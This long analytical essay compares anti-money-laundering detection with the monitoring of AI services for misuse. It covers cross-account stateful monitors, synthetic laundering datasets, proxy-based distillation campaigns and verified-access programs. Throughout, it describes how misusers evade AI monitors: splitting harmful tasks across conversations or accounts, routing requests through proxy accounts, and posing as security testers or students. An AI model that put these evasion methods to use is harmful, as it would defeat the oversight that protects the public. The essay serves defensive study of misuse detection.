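To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a collection of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and computer security. They started the harmless ones from questions that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so the monitor could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B with further training. It detected harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors while keeping needless refusals low, including in subjects and against attack methods absent from its training. But whoever builds such a collection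 knows the goal of every conversation in advance, whereas a monitor in ordinary use has to infer the goal before it can assess whether the user has enough to achieve it.

*TRACE* (2026) is a related defense that extracts cues from the whole conversation, scores two hypotheses about it and chooses how to respond. An analyst does something similar when looking for an innocent reason for a pair of $9,900 deposits. Weighing two explanations should help with a novelist who asks about poisons, provided that the innocent hypothesis is specific enough to include novelists.

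### Collecting evidence across conversations

People can stop one conversation and start another, so some monitors keep a record for the whole account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a simple design in which a classifier scores every request and the monitor saves up to 30 of the most suspicious. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved requests and decides whether the user is harmful. The test users had between 10 and 400 earlier requests.

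Saving the most suspicious requests worked better than saving the most recent ones, because a busy user's ordinary messages soon push older ones out of a short memory. A bank's rolling window doesn't have this problem, since a hundred card payments don't erase a cash deposit. However, selecting someone's 30 most alarming messages out of 400 gives the reader a distorted picture of that person, and could make a novelist's questions look dreadful.

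Data for testing these monitors are mostly artificial. DecomposedHarm, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in 2025 alongside a monitor for single conversations, covers 4,641 tasks but includes no unrelated requests from other people. Sun, Li and colleagues assembled 3.62 million requests to more closely resemble the traffic of a large service. These include parts of 8,681 harmful tasks and about 250,000 harmless ones, plus about 604,000 requests that belong to no larger task. The team used the same models to split the harmful and harmless tasks so that a monitor could not tell them apart by writing style.

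TwinGate, the monitor built by Sun, Li and colleagues, uses no account information. It uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers trained one encoder to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful purpose, even if the wording has little in common. This training could also group together innocent people who are interested in the same subject, so they left the second encoder unchanged as a check on the first.

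TwinGate achieved a recall above 76% on harmful tasks it had not encountered in training, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% and very little added delay. These are good results for a system that doesn't know who sent each request. Still, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag up to 20,000 of them, and the person whose request completes a suspicious group may have no connection to the other requests in it.

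### A monitor for attacks spread over many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues studied a harder setting, in which AI agents carry out long computer tasks and an attacker divides one operation among several accounts. They first built such an attack to test monitors. An ordinary monitor, which judged one agent's work at a time, caught it only about 20% of the time at modest false-positive rates. The same monitor caught nearly every attack that divided a task into steps within a single conversation. Splitting the attack across accounts left the monitor with too little evidence in any one place.

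Their stateful monitor works in several stages:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request, together with its context, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An encoder turns the request and its context into a list of numbers.
3. The system compares this list with the center of each existing cluster, a group of similar earlier activity from any account. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
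4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious entries, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
5. If the new request is very suspicious, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together. It then allows or refuses the request.

The fifth stage lets several moderate suspicions trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. It also reduces the total work, because the most demanding step is rare. Comparing a request with cluster centers takes far less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and for about 99% of requests the added delay was negligible.

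Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test five times with fresh samples of that traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if it contained any refusal. Both monitors used the same OpenAI model, an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison isolates the value of memory fairly well.

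| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about a fifth more attacks than the ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate. When both were set to catch 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor disturbed fewer than half as many innocent users. It also caught attacks sooner, often before they reached their most harmful stage.

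The low base rate of harmful conversations is still a problem. In one of the streams, 272 harmful conversations were mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if the monitor had stopped every harmful conversation, about 60% of those it interrupted would have been harmless. An occasional refusal may be tolerable with that many false alarms, but a ban or a call to the police would not be.

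The false positives also depend on the rule the monitor was enforcing. For the test, Brown and colleagues treated exercises from hacking competitions as forbidden, and they note in the monitor's instructions that such a policy may block legitimate defensive work. The operator of a real service would want to allow many of those users.

Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. Their work led to improvements and unexpectedly showed that the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because people who try this reuse variants of the same text in different sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues say that it doesn't solve the problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable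 Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that stateful monitors in general weaken when a company cannot link the accounts involved.

### What there is to add up

Banks and Brown and colleagues' monitor both start by grouping activity that seems related. They then take the difficult step of adding up signs too weak to act on alone, and send the few worst cases to a slower, more careful review.

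Two deposits of $9,900 total $19,800 regardless of their order or who makes them, but harmful knowledge can't be added up this way. Ten versions of the same question may bring a user no closer to doing harm, while one small missing detail may be all they need. Brown and colleagues add up suspicion scores, which is a sensible way to decide what deserves a closer look. But the total reflects how alarming a model finds the requests, so an innocent security team could score higher than a patient criminal.

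Averaging the scores is worse than adding them. If one of twenty messages scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.14. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which separately checks a request's intent, context and consistency, as well as the answer, cites an analysis showing that averaging risk across turns is insufficient by construction. TurnGate avoids adding scores by checking whether the user now has enough information to cause harm. That is a better test, but it requires expert judgment about the particular harm, and two chemists might well disagree.

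The bank's limit is also public. Honest customers can find out when the bank will report them, and people who try to avoid a report tend to leave a cluster of deposits just beneath the limit, at amounts like $9,900. AI companies generally don't publish the score at which a monitor steps in, and they can change it at any time. This makes the limit harder to avoid, but reviewers lose the most recognizable sign of structuring because users can't aim just below a score they don't know. Innocent users also get no warning that their next question will trigger the monitor.

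Finally, splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a crime, but no law forbids splitting a question. A bank with good reason to think that a customer split a deposit for this purpose can report it without knowing where the money came from. An AI company could be certain that a user split up a task and still have found nothing wrong. Programmers and students routinely work this way, and asking for one step at a time is often the best way to get a good answer. The company also has to work out what the parts were for. Until it has a convincing answer, it has a much better case for withholding the piece that would complete the harm than for punishing the person who asked.

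## Layering: hiding who is behind a request

Layering means putting other accounts, companies or people between an act and whoever is responsible for it. It differs from splitting up a deposit or a task, which makes the act look smaller. Launderers layer money, and the closest equivalent on an AI service is sending a request through an account that belongs, at least on paper, to somebody else.

### Shell companies, funnel accounts and rapid pass-through

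A shell company has little or no business of its own, but it can open a bank account, sign contracts and own other companies. The bank sees the company's name. FFIEC notes that owners may hire nominee services, which set up shell companies and open the companies' accounts while hiding the owner's identity. The beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the money, can then be several companies removed from the account.

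A funnel account collects money from many sources and sends it on to a few recipients. In rapid pass-through, money leaves an account almost as soon as it arrives. One FFIEC red flag combines the two. A customer receives many small transfers and almost immediately wires most of the money to another city or country, in a way that doesn't fit the customer's business. A real business usually keeps some of its income for wages, rent and taxes, so an account that is nearly always empty may well be used on someone else's behalf.

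The drug dealer with the restaurant could have paid for the apartment with one transfer to the seller, but sent the money through three companies. For each company, an investigator can ask what would have changed if the money had skipped it. A wholesaler delivers goods and a lender takes on risk, but the consultants may have given no advice, and the company abroad may only have forwarded the money. Such needless complexity is a sign of layering because it has few uses besides concealment.

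Honest arrangements can also look needless from outside. Companies keep subsidiaries for tax reasons or to limit liability, and employers pay staff through payroll firms.

### Four patterns among five accounts

Investigators with records from several accounts can draw them as a graph, with a point for each account and an arrow for each payment. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eight payments among five accounts at three banks.

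| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 3 | A (Bank 1) | C (Bank 1) | $1,400 |
| May 15 | B (Bank 2) | C (Bank 1) | €710 |
| May 18 | E (Bank 3) | C (Bank 1) | $950 |
| June 1 | C (Bank 1) | D (Bank 3) | 1,200 Swiss francs |
| June 27 | E (Bank 3) | D (Bank 3) | €2,300 |
| July 7 | D (Bank 3) | A (Bank 1) | $1,100 |
| July 14 | B (Bank 2) | E (Bank 3) | $650 |
| July 20 | E (Bank 3) | D (Bank 3) | $2,500 |

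These payments contain four of the patterns that investigators look for.

| Pattern | What happens | In the example | An innocent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Several accounts pay one | A, B and E pay C | Customers pay a shop |
| Fan-out | One account pays several | E pays C and D | An employer pays wages |
| Cycle | Money returns to the account it left | A pays C, C pays D, D pays A | Three firms buy from one another |
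| Scatter-gather | One account pays several, which all pay the same final account | B pays C and E, which both pay D | A homeowner pays two builders who use the same supplier |

Altman and colleagues present only the cycle as laundering, and they call cycles a strong indicator of it. Fan-in and fan-out are much weaker signs. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AMLgentex* that both also occur in normal traffic. If eight payments are enough to produce all four shapes, a search through millions of payments will find many shapes unrelated to laundering.

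The dates matter too. C paid D before D paid A, so A's money could have traveled the whole way round. If D had paid A first, the arrows would form the same loop, but A's money could not have come back that way. The software Altman and colleagues used in their own tests looked for cycles within a single day, so it would have missed this loop, which took 65 days.

Each bank sees only the payments that touch its own accounts. Bank 1 can see the whole cycle because A and C are both its customers, but none of the three banks can see the whole scatter-gather pattern. Bank 2 sees B pay C and E but not what they do with the money. Bank 1 misses everything that goes through E, and Bank 3 misses B's payment to C.

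### Scores on IBM's synthetic data

Real bank records are confidential, so researchers mostly test laundering detectors on invented ones. Altman and colleagues at IBM built AMLworld, a simulated economy in which people and companies earn, spend and pay each other. A few of them launder income from crimes such as smuggling and extortion. The simulator tracks the illicit money and labels every payment that contains some of it. Across the six published datasets, laundering accounts for between 1 in 1,948 and 1 in 807 transactions.

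Many of the best results come from graph neural networks, which start with a list of numbers for each account and each payment. In each round, the network updates each account's list using its payments and the accounts at the other end of them. After two rounds, the list reflects accounts two payments away. The network then scores each payment using the payment's details and the lists of the two accounts it connects.

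On the small dataset with more laundering, a standard network had an F1 score of only 28.7%. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) raised this to 57.2%, mainly by letting the network follow payments backward and recognize which ones came from the same account. Bilgi and Atasu (2024), in *MEGA*, went further by combining all the payments from each sender before comparing senders. A network that pools every payment at once can't reliably tell whether one sender made the largest single payment or sent the most in total. Their best version overall had these scores:

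| AMLworld dataset | Share of laundering | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, more laundering | 0.102% | 74% | 77% | 71% |
| Medium, more laundering | 0.110% | 78% | 84% | 73% |
| Large, more laundering | 0.124% | 77% | 84% | 71% |
| Small, less laundering | 0.051% | 46% | 66% | 36% |
| Medium, less laundering | 0.051% | 49% | 76% | 37% |
| Large, less laundering | 0.057% | 38% | 57% | 29% |

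Recall, the share of laundering transactions that the network finds, falls by about half on the datasets with less laundering. Altman and colleagues say that criminals in those datasets launder less often and spread their schemes over a longer time.

Knowing who paid whom helps detect laundering. When Bilgi and Atasu shuffled the senders but kept the amounts and dates, F1 on the medium dataset with more laundering fell from 78% to 69%. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared a graph network with XGBoost, a widely used method that scored each payment without following the connections between accounts. Averaged over all thresholds, precision was about 65% for the network and 38% for XGBoost. But XGBoost can do well when it is given features computed from the graph, such as counts of cycles. With these features, it reached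 an F1 of 63% in tests by Altman and colleagues, compared with 57% for their best graph network.

These are much stronger signals than any single red flag. At the rate in the last row of the table, about 570 in a million transactions would be laundering. The network would detect about 166 of them and raise about 124 false alerts, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 2,300, compared with 90 for the invented flag used earlier to explain Bayes' rule.

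Other methods do far worse at the same base rate. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tested methods that score the shape of the payments around an account. On the small dataset with more laundering, one method ranked a laundering case above an innocent one about 81% of the time, but its average precision was below 1%.

### What synthetic data cannot show

A likelihood ratio of 2,300 may also mean that simulated launderers are too easy to catch. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept AMLworld's ordinary payments but used software to make the laundering harder to detect. One graph network's F1 score fell from 64% to 50%. The best network scored 49% on their own dataset, which also contains adaptive laundering, compared with 71% for the best network on AMLworld. *Tide* (2026) similarly criticizes existing generators for often ignoring timing and leaving out the more sophisticated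 schemes.

In AMLworld's large dataset with less laundering, only 19,461 of the 100,604 laundering transactions belong to one of eight named patterns. The simulated criminals make the rest look like ordinary spending, such as wages and supplies. Even a perfect search for the eight patterns would therefore find only 19% of the laundering transactions.

The scores in the table also depend on one network seeing every bank's transactions, which no bank can do. When Altman and colleagues limited each of the 30 busiest banks to its own records, detection was generally worse than when the banks pooled their transactions into one graph.

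Labels in real data are also poor. A simulator has a record of every crime, while a bank mostly has its own suspicious activity reports, which Östman and colleagues say often contain unverified suspicions. If a model trained on these reports finds a scheme that analysts always missed, the detection will be scored as a false positive against the bank's records.

Altman and colleagues compared AMLworld with real data. Its number of transactions per account roughly matches US Federal Reserve figures. Two of its laundering patterns account for around 1 in 21,000 transactions, about the same as at a large Italian bank. But the Italian figure includes only the laundering that researchers found. A simulator's designers can check ordinary payments against real data, but they have to guess much of what undetected launderers do.

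In one respect, AMLworld may make the task harder than it is for banks, which know something about their customers. When Chen and colleagues added personal and business profiles to their dataset, average precision improved for all four graph networks they tested.

### The customer behind the account

An AI company can know a lot about an account without knowing who wants the answers. A reseller buys access and sells it on. A proxy service forwards requests from people the company never deals with, and a single organization can open hundreds of accounts under false names. All of these hide the user from the AI company, as a shell company hides its owner from a bank.

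This pattern can also be innocent. A business that builds a homework app on a language model may send thousands of students' requests through one account, which is a fan-in. Many people use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, for privacy or because their employer requires it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of hiding in this way while using Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude.

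Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic says that such companies get access through commercial proxy services, which replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The proxy collected the requests and then spread them across its accounts, and Anthropic could directly observe only the second step.

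Individual requests revealed little. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights supported by complete reasoning. An office worker might write the same thing, but Anthropic saw variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A stateful monitor that compares requests across accounts could find this repetition, although it would not reveal who was responsible.

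Anthropic identified the companies mainly from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. The DeepSeek accounts had synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the technical data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

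Anthropic describes this evidence but doesn't publish the underlying records. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded publicly when the article appeared. Some support comes from OpenAI, which is also a competitor. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

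### From social media posts to a false institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company traced AI-generated social media posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users were very likely in Russia. Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be based in Israel. The users had connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

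The accounts led to a larger operation, most of which did not involve ChatGPT. The institute's website published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia and claimed famous academics as the institute's experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests that it was machine-translated from a Slavic language.

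One user had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but most of the operation's social media posts got few views. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the Russian users.

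Investigators could start with the posts because influence campaigns have to publish something. A company that distills a model can keep every answer private, so investigators have less to find outside the AI service.

### Why fiction is a weaker counterpart

Wrapping a request in fiction or role-play differs from layering because it can hide why the user wants the answer but not who they are, even though it puts a character between the user and the question. Someone who wants to poison a relative could ask how the villain of a novel would do it. They would still be typing the request themselves, and the company may have their name and card number. Tracing the account would identify them without showing whether they are writing a novel.

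Fiction hides a person's purpose rather than their identity, so it resembles a false invoice more than a proxy. A false invoice gives an innocent reason for a payment between two companies the bank already knows. The bank tests that reason by checking whether anyone delivered the goods. An AI company can apply the novelist test by checking whether the story needs the requested details.

Role-play is also too common to be suspicious. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt starts by giving Claude a role, but many people start their prompts the same way just to get a better answer.

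### Which signals did the work

In the distillation cases, account data was the main evidence of who was behind the requests. Payments and timing helped show that apparently separate accounts belonged together, and outside evidence, such as staff profiles and product plans, helped connect them to a company. The wording of the prompts was useful mainly in bulk, because repetition made ordinary prompts look unusual.

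The wording of the requests was stronger evidence in the Russian case. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, which is hard to explain innocently when the posts come from a supposedly Israeli institute. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which people running false American and Chinese immigrant personas asked ChatGPT to polish their own work reports. Those reports revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret. Banks rarely get evidence like this because launderers don't usually show them their plans.

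But OpenAI could not have learned how large the Russian operation was from the prompts alone. It also needed the public posts, the website and the original articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one cluster of ChatGPT accounts appears to have supplied text to a network of social media accounts that were not openly connected. An AI company that looked only at its own service would have seen only someone translating and writing posts.

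Companies publish the cases they trace, so we can't tell from these examples how often tracing fails. Tracing is probably harder when users spread their work over several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly finds malicious users who appear to rely on more than one company's models. Each company then has only part of the record, like the three banks that each saw part of B's payments to D.

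## Stated purposes that do not match behaviour

A bank can know who owns an account and still be wrong about what the account is for, so it asks customers what they do and compares their answers with their transactions. AI companies can similarly compare users' stated purposes with their behaviour, but users can claim almost any purpose and seldom have to prove it.

### What the bank expects of a customer

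Banks use customer due diligence to build a profile of each customer, then judge later activity against it. The profile covers the customer's identity, occupation and expected transactions, including the countries the customer expects to send money to. For a company, it also covers the business and its beneficial owners. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on compliance programs treats developing these profiles and monitoring transactions as parts of ongoing due diligence, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN issues proposed rule revising the AML program requirements for financial institutions*. Banks would also have to give more attention to higher-risk customers.

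The profile has a weakness, because the customer supplied much of it. A launderer who plans to deposit $50,000 in cash every month can say so when opening the account, and the deposits will then match. Banks therefore also compare each customer with similar customers. One of FFIEC's red flags is a shop whose cash deposits differ dramatically from those of similar businesses in the same area. That comparison can expose a business that has exaggerated its sales from the start. The customer's own history is more useful when criminals take over an established business and its deposits suddenly change.

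### A café with too much cash

Suppose a café tells its bank to expect about $12,000 a month in cash and $40,000 in card payments, and for two years that is roughly what arrives. Then the cash deposits triple to $36,000 a month, while card payments stay at $40,000. (These figures are invented.)

If the café had become more popular, card payments should have risen too. Customers used to pay about 23% of the total in cash. At that share, $36,000 in cash would come with $120,000 in card payments. FFIEC lists a similar red flag for dealings between banks, in which cash deposits increase rapidly with no corresponding increase in other deposits.

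The flat card payments also make some innocent explanations unlikely. A broken card reader or a discount for cash would reduce card payments by moving existing customers to cash. A new weekend market stall that takes only cash would fit the figures much better.

The analyst can then look at what the café buys. At $8 a sale, an extra $24,000 means 3,000 more sales a month, or about 100 a day, and the café would need more coffee, milk and cups. If supplies cost 30% of the sale price, payments to suppliers should rise by about $7,200 a month. If they haven't risen, the bank has a much stronger reason for suspicion than the cash alone would give it. But the records would look the same if the owner used to keep most of the cash at home and has started banking it.

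The bank can compare the café with others on the street. If their cash deposits have also tripled, there may be a festival or a large building site nearby. But the bank has to choose similar cafés, since one that serves market traders will take more cash than one in an office tower.

### The rule proposed in November 2026

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed three changes to what banks must find out about the beneficial owners of companies. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), describes the changes as limited.

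Banks would no longer have to collect the same information about owners each time a company opens another account. FinCEN has already lifted this requirement by order, and the proposed rule would write the change into the regulation. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authorities issue these taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number.

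In Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the rule would cut unnecessary burden and give institutions more flexibility. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many US banks, welcomed it. WilmerHale also approves of ending the repeated collection, which it says has little value and annoys customers. It calls the other two changes more politically controversial. They carry out an executive order by President Trump that links unlawful immigration to financial crime. WilmerHale warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why a bank asked these questions and whether it passed the answers to immigration authorities. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

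None of this would do much to explain the café's deposits, because the bank couldn't learn from the owner's immigration status whether the café had sold any coffee. But the basic duty to identify owners has become more important. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes, so a bank's own questions may now produce the best record of who is behind such a company.

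### What a bank may ask

An analyst who can't tell whether a customer is running a market stall or laundering money can ask the customer. When US regulators consulted the public about payment fraud in 2025, some respondents asked how openly banks could talk to customers, since the law forbids revealing that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC replied on September 2, 2026, in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*.

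The statement confirms that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, even if the customer is the subject of a SAR. The bank may also ask who sent or will receive a transfer, request documents to understand what the customer does, and tell the customer that it is restricting or closing the account because of suspected fraud. A customer who knows the system may guess from this that the bank has filed a report, but the agencies say that discussing the underlying facts does not by itself reveal one. The statement changes no legal requirement. Morrison Foerster reads it as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming.

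The bank can therefore ask the café's owner about the extra cash and request the stall's rental agreement. An honest owner can then explain the cash before the bank restricts the account. Asking also warns a dishonest owner, who may move the money or forge an agreement. But a forged agreement gives the bank something definite to check, such as whether the market exists and whether the stall's rent ever left the account.

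A language model can also immediately ask what a request is for, but there is usually no document, such as a rental agreement, that it can request to verify the answer.

### When a claim carries information

Economists have a theory of when such claims deserve belief, called signalling. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but less able people find it harder to get a degree. The degree can therefore be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. In its simplest form, a claim separates honest people from liars when

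**cost to an honest person < benefit of being believed < cost to a liar**

The café's supply bills come reasonably close to meeting this condition. An honest café buys supplies anyway, but a launderer who wanted convincing records would have to spend $7,200 a month, or 30% of the laundered money, on supplies and then throw them away. Some launderers would pay that, but others would look for something cheaper.

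A thief can type "I test security systems for a living" to a chatbot as quickly as a real tester can, so the claim doesn't show that the user is honest. It may even count slightly against the user, since honest people often don't think to explain themselves. For example, if one in ten real testers who ask a certain question mentions the job, and five in ten thieves who ask it pretend to have that job, the claim multiplies the odds that the user is a thief by five.

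A claim that anyone could easily make is still useful when the user has no reason to lie. A nurse who mentions the job to get a more technical explanation of a common drug would gain nothing by inventing it, so a model can reasonably believe the claim. Users have a reason to lie when a claim would get them help that the model would otherwise withhold.

### False testers, false students and real scientists

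People have lied to AI models about why they want help. In the 2025 hacking campaign against about thirty targets, the attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Google's threat intelligence group reported in November 2025 that a user linked to China had presented requests as part of a hacking competition, and that users linked to Iran had posed as students working on a university project. These are good disguises because many real testers, competitors and students ask similar questions.

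Even a true description of the user doesn't establish what they intend. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder, a physician, reports five cases in *Anthropic report* (2026). The cases don't prove that the scientists wanted a weapon, because research that could support one may have another purpose, but they show that Anthropic was worried about people whose profession would have made their questions look normal.

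### How a stated purpose changes a model's judgment

Tests suggest that stated purposes strongly affect how models respond. In *OOD-MMSafe*, models recognized danger far better when users stated a malicious purpose. In *Useless but Safe?*, models were more likely to help when users gave an innocent explanation.

Signalling theory suggests that models should give more weight to an admission of malicious intent than to a claim of a harmless purpose. Few people gain anything by falsely claiming to be malicious, apart from those who are joking or testing the model. Anthropic's rules for security professionals are consistent with this, since they bar even approved experts from making requests with stated malicious intent.

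In *Useless but Safe?*, the innocent explanations were true, so a model that accepted every plausible story would have done well. A better test of whether models accept explanations too readily would pair each true explanation with an identical one from someone with a harmful goal. If the requests are also identical, no model can distinguish the two users, and the company has to decide how the model should answer both.

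Context can also come from material the user did not write. In September 2026, Sebastian van de Meer, a German security researcher, was using Claude when a classifier stopped an answer and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer's *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, which might be why they flagged a session with no offensive purpose. A bank that misreads a deposit can ask the customer to explain it, but asking the user may not help here because the user may not know which file triggered the classifier.

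### Ignoring the reason

The simplest response is to give everyone the same answer. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would share less about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, including facts that anyone can find on other websites. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, describe how the attacker got the weapons or compare in detail how much harm attacks caused. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

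OpenAI trains ChatGPT to distinguish harmless talk of violence from dangerous talk, but the October limits on one narrow subject apply to both. Users can no longer get more detail on that subject by lying about their purpose, so they have no reason to lie. However, historians and novelists get the same reduced answer as someone planning an attack.

The historian loses fairly little when the detail is easy to find elsewhere, since they can go to a library. A person planning an attack can go there too, so the strongest case for the limits is probably that ChatGPT can collect scattered facts and compare them in seconds, which a library can't do. Ignoring users' stated reasons would do much more harm in computer security, where a refusal can leave a defender unable to test a repair.

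OpenAI also plans to withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if they show no sign of violent intent. This restriction depends on the user's age, whatever their reason for asking. Software estimates age from signals such as behavior, and adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can confirm their age through an outside company, Persona.

### Verifying the reason

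Verified access lets a provider rely on evidence instead of the user's word. Anthropic's generally available models block most computer security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but users can still have their code reviewed and known flaws patched. Professionals who need more can apply for one of three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

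| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, developing attack tools | Authorized tests of power grids or flight systems |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity and a description of the work | Also the testing team or firm's record | Also authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access is too limited |
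| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without one of the listed industry credentials must have registered at least a year ago and employ at least two testers with recognized certifications. It also needs public information about its services and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

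These checks rely on signalling, since a real testing firm already has most of the evidence, while an impostor would have to register a company, wait a year and find two people who can pass the exams. A government-backed hacking group could do that, but a person who only types a false job title could not. Defense Access is easier to fake, because a real person can show a real passport and lie about the work, but the passport does give Anthropic a name to connect to any later misuse.

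Approved accounts are also worth stealing. Anthropic requires approved organizations to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and to replace access keys at least every seven days. Organizations need separate approval to serve customers with their access, which should make it harder for a hidden reseller to operate through a verified firm. Anthropic forbids some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

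OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization and authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also be consistent with the organization's mission. A bank makes the same kind of comparison when it asks why a technology company is suddenly buying medicines in bulk. The check would raise doubts about an economics institute that wanted help with viruses, but not about a researcher with bad intentions at a virology laboratory.

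Most evidence on the results of restricted access concerns its benefits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released generally. According to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026), participants had found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws with it. The project started with about 50 organizations and later added around 150. The number of flaws found suggests that refusing everyone would have hurt defenders, but it doesn't measure how well the broader program, with its open applications, keeps out impostors.

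### Watching what comes next

A company can also accept a stated purpose for the moment and check whether later requests fit it. The claim then sets expectations, as the café's profile does. Someone who says they are learning to protect a small company's network will probably ask about passwords, backups and updates. If they then ask about a hospital they have no connection with, the earlier claim makes the new request look stranger.

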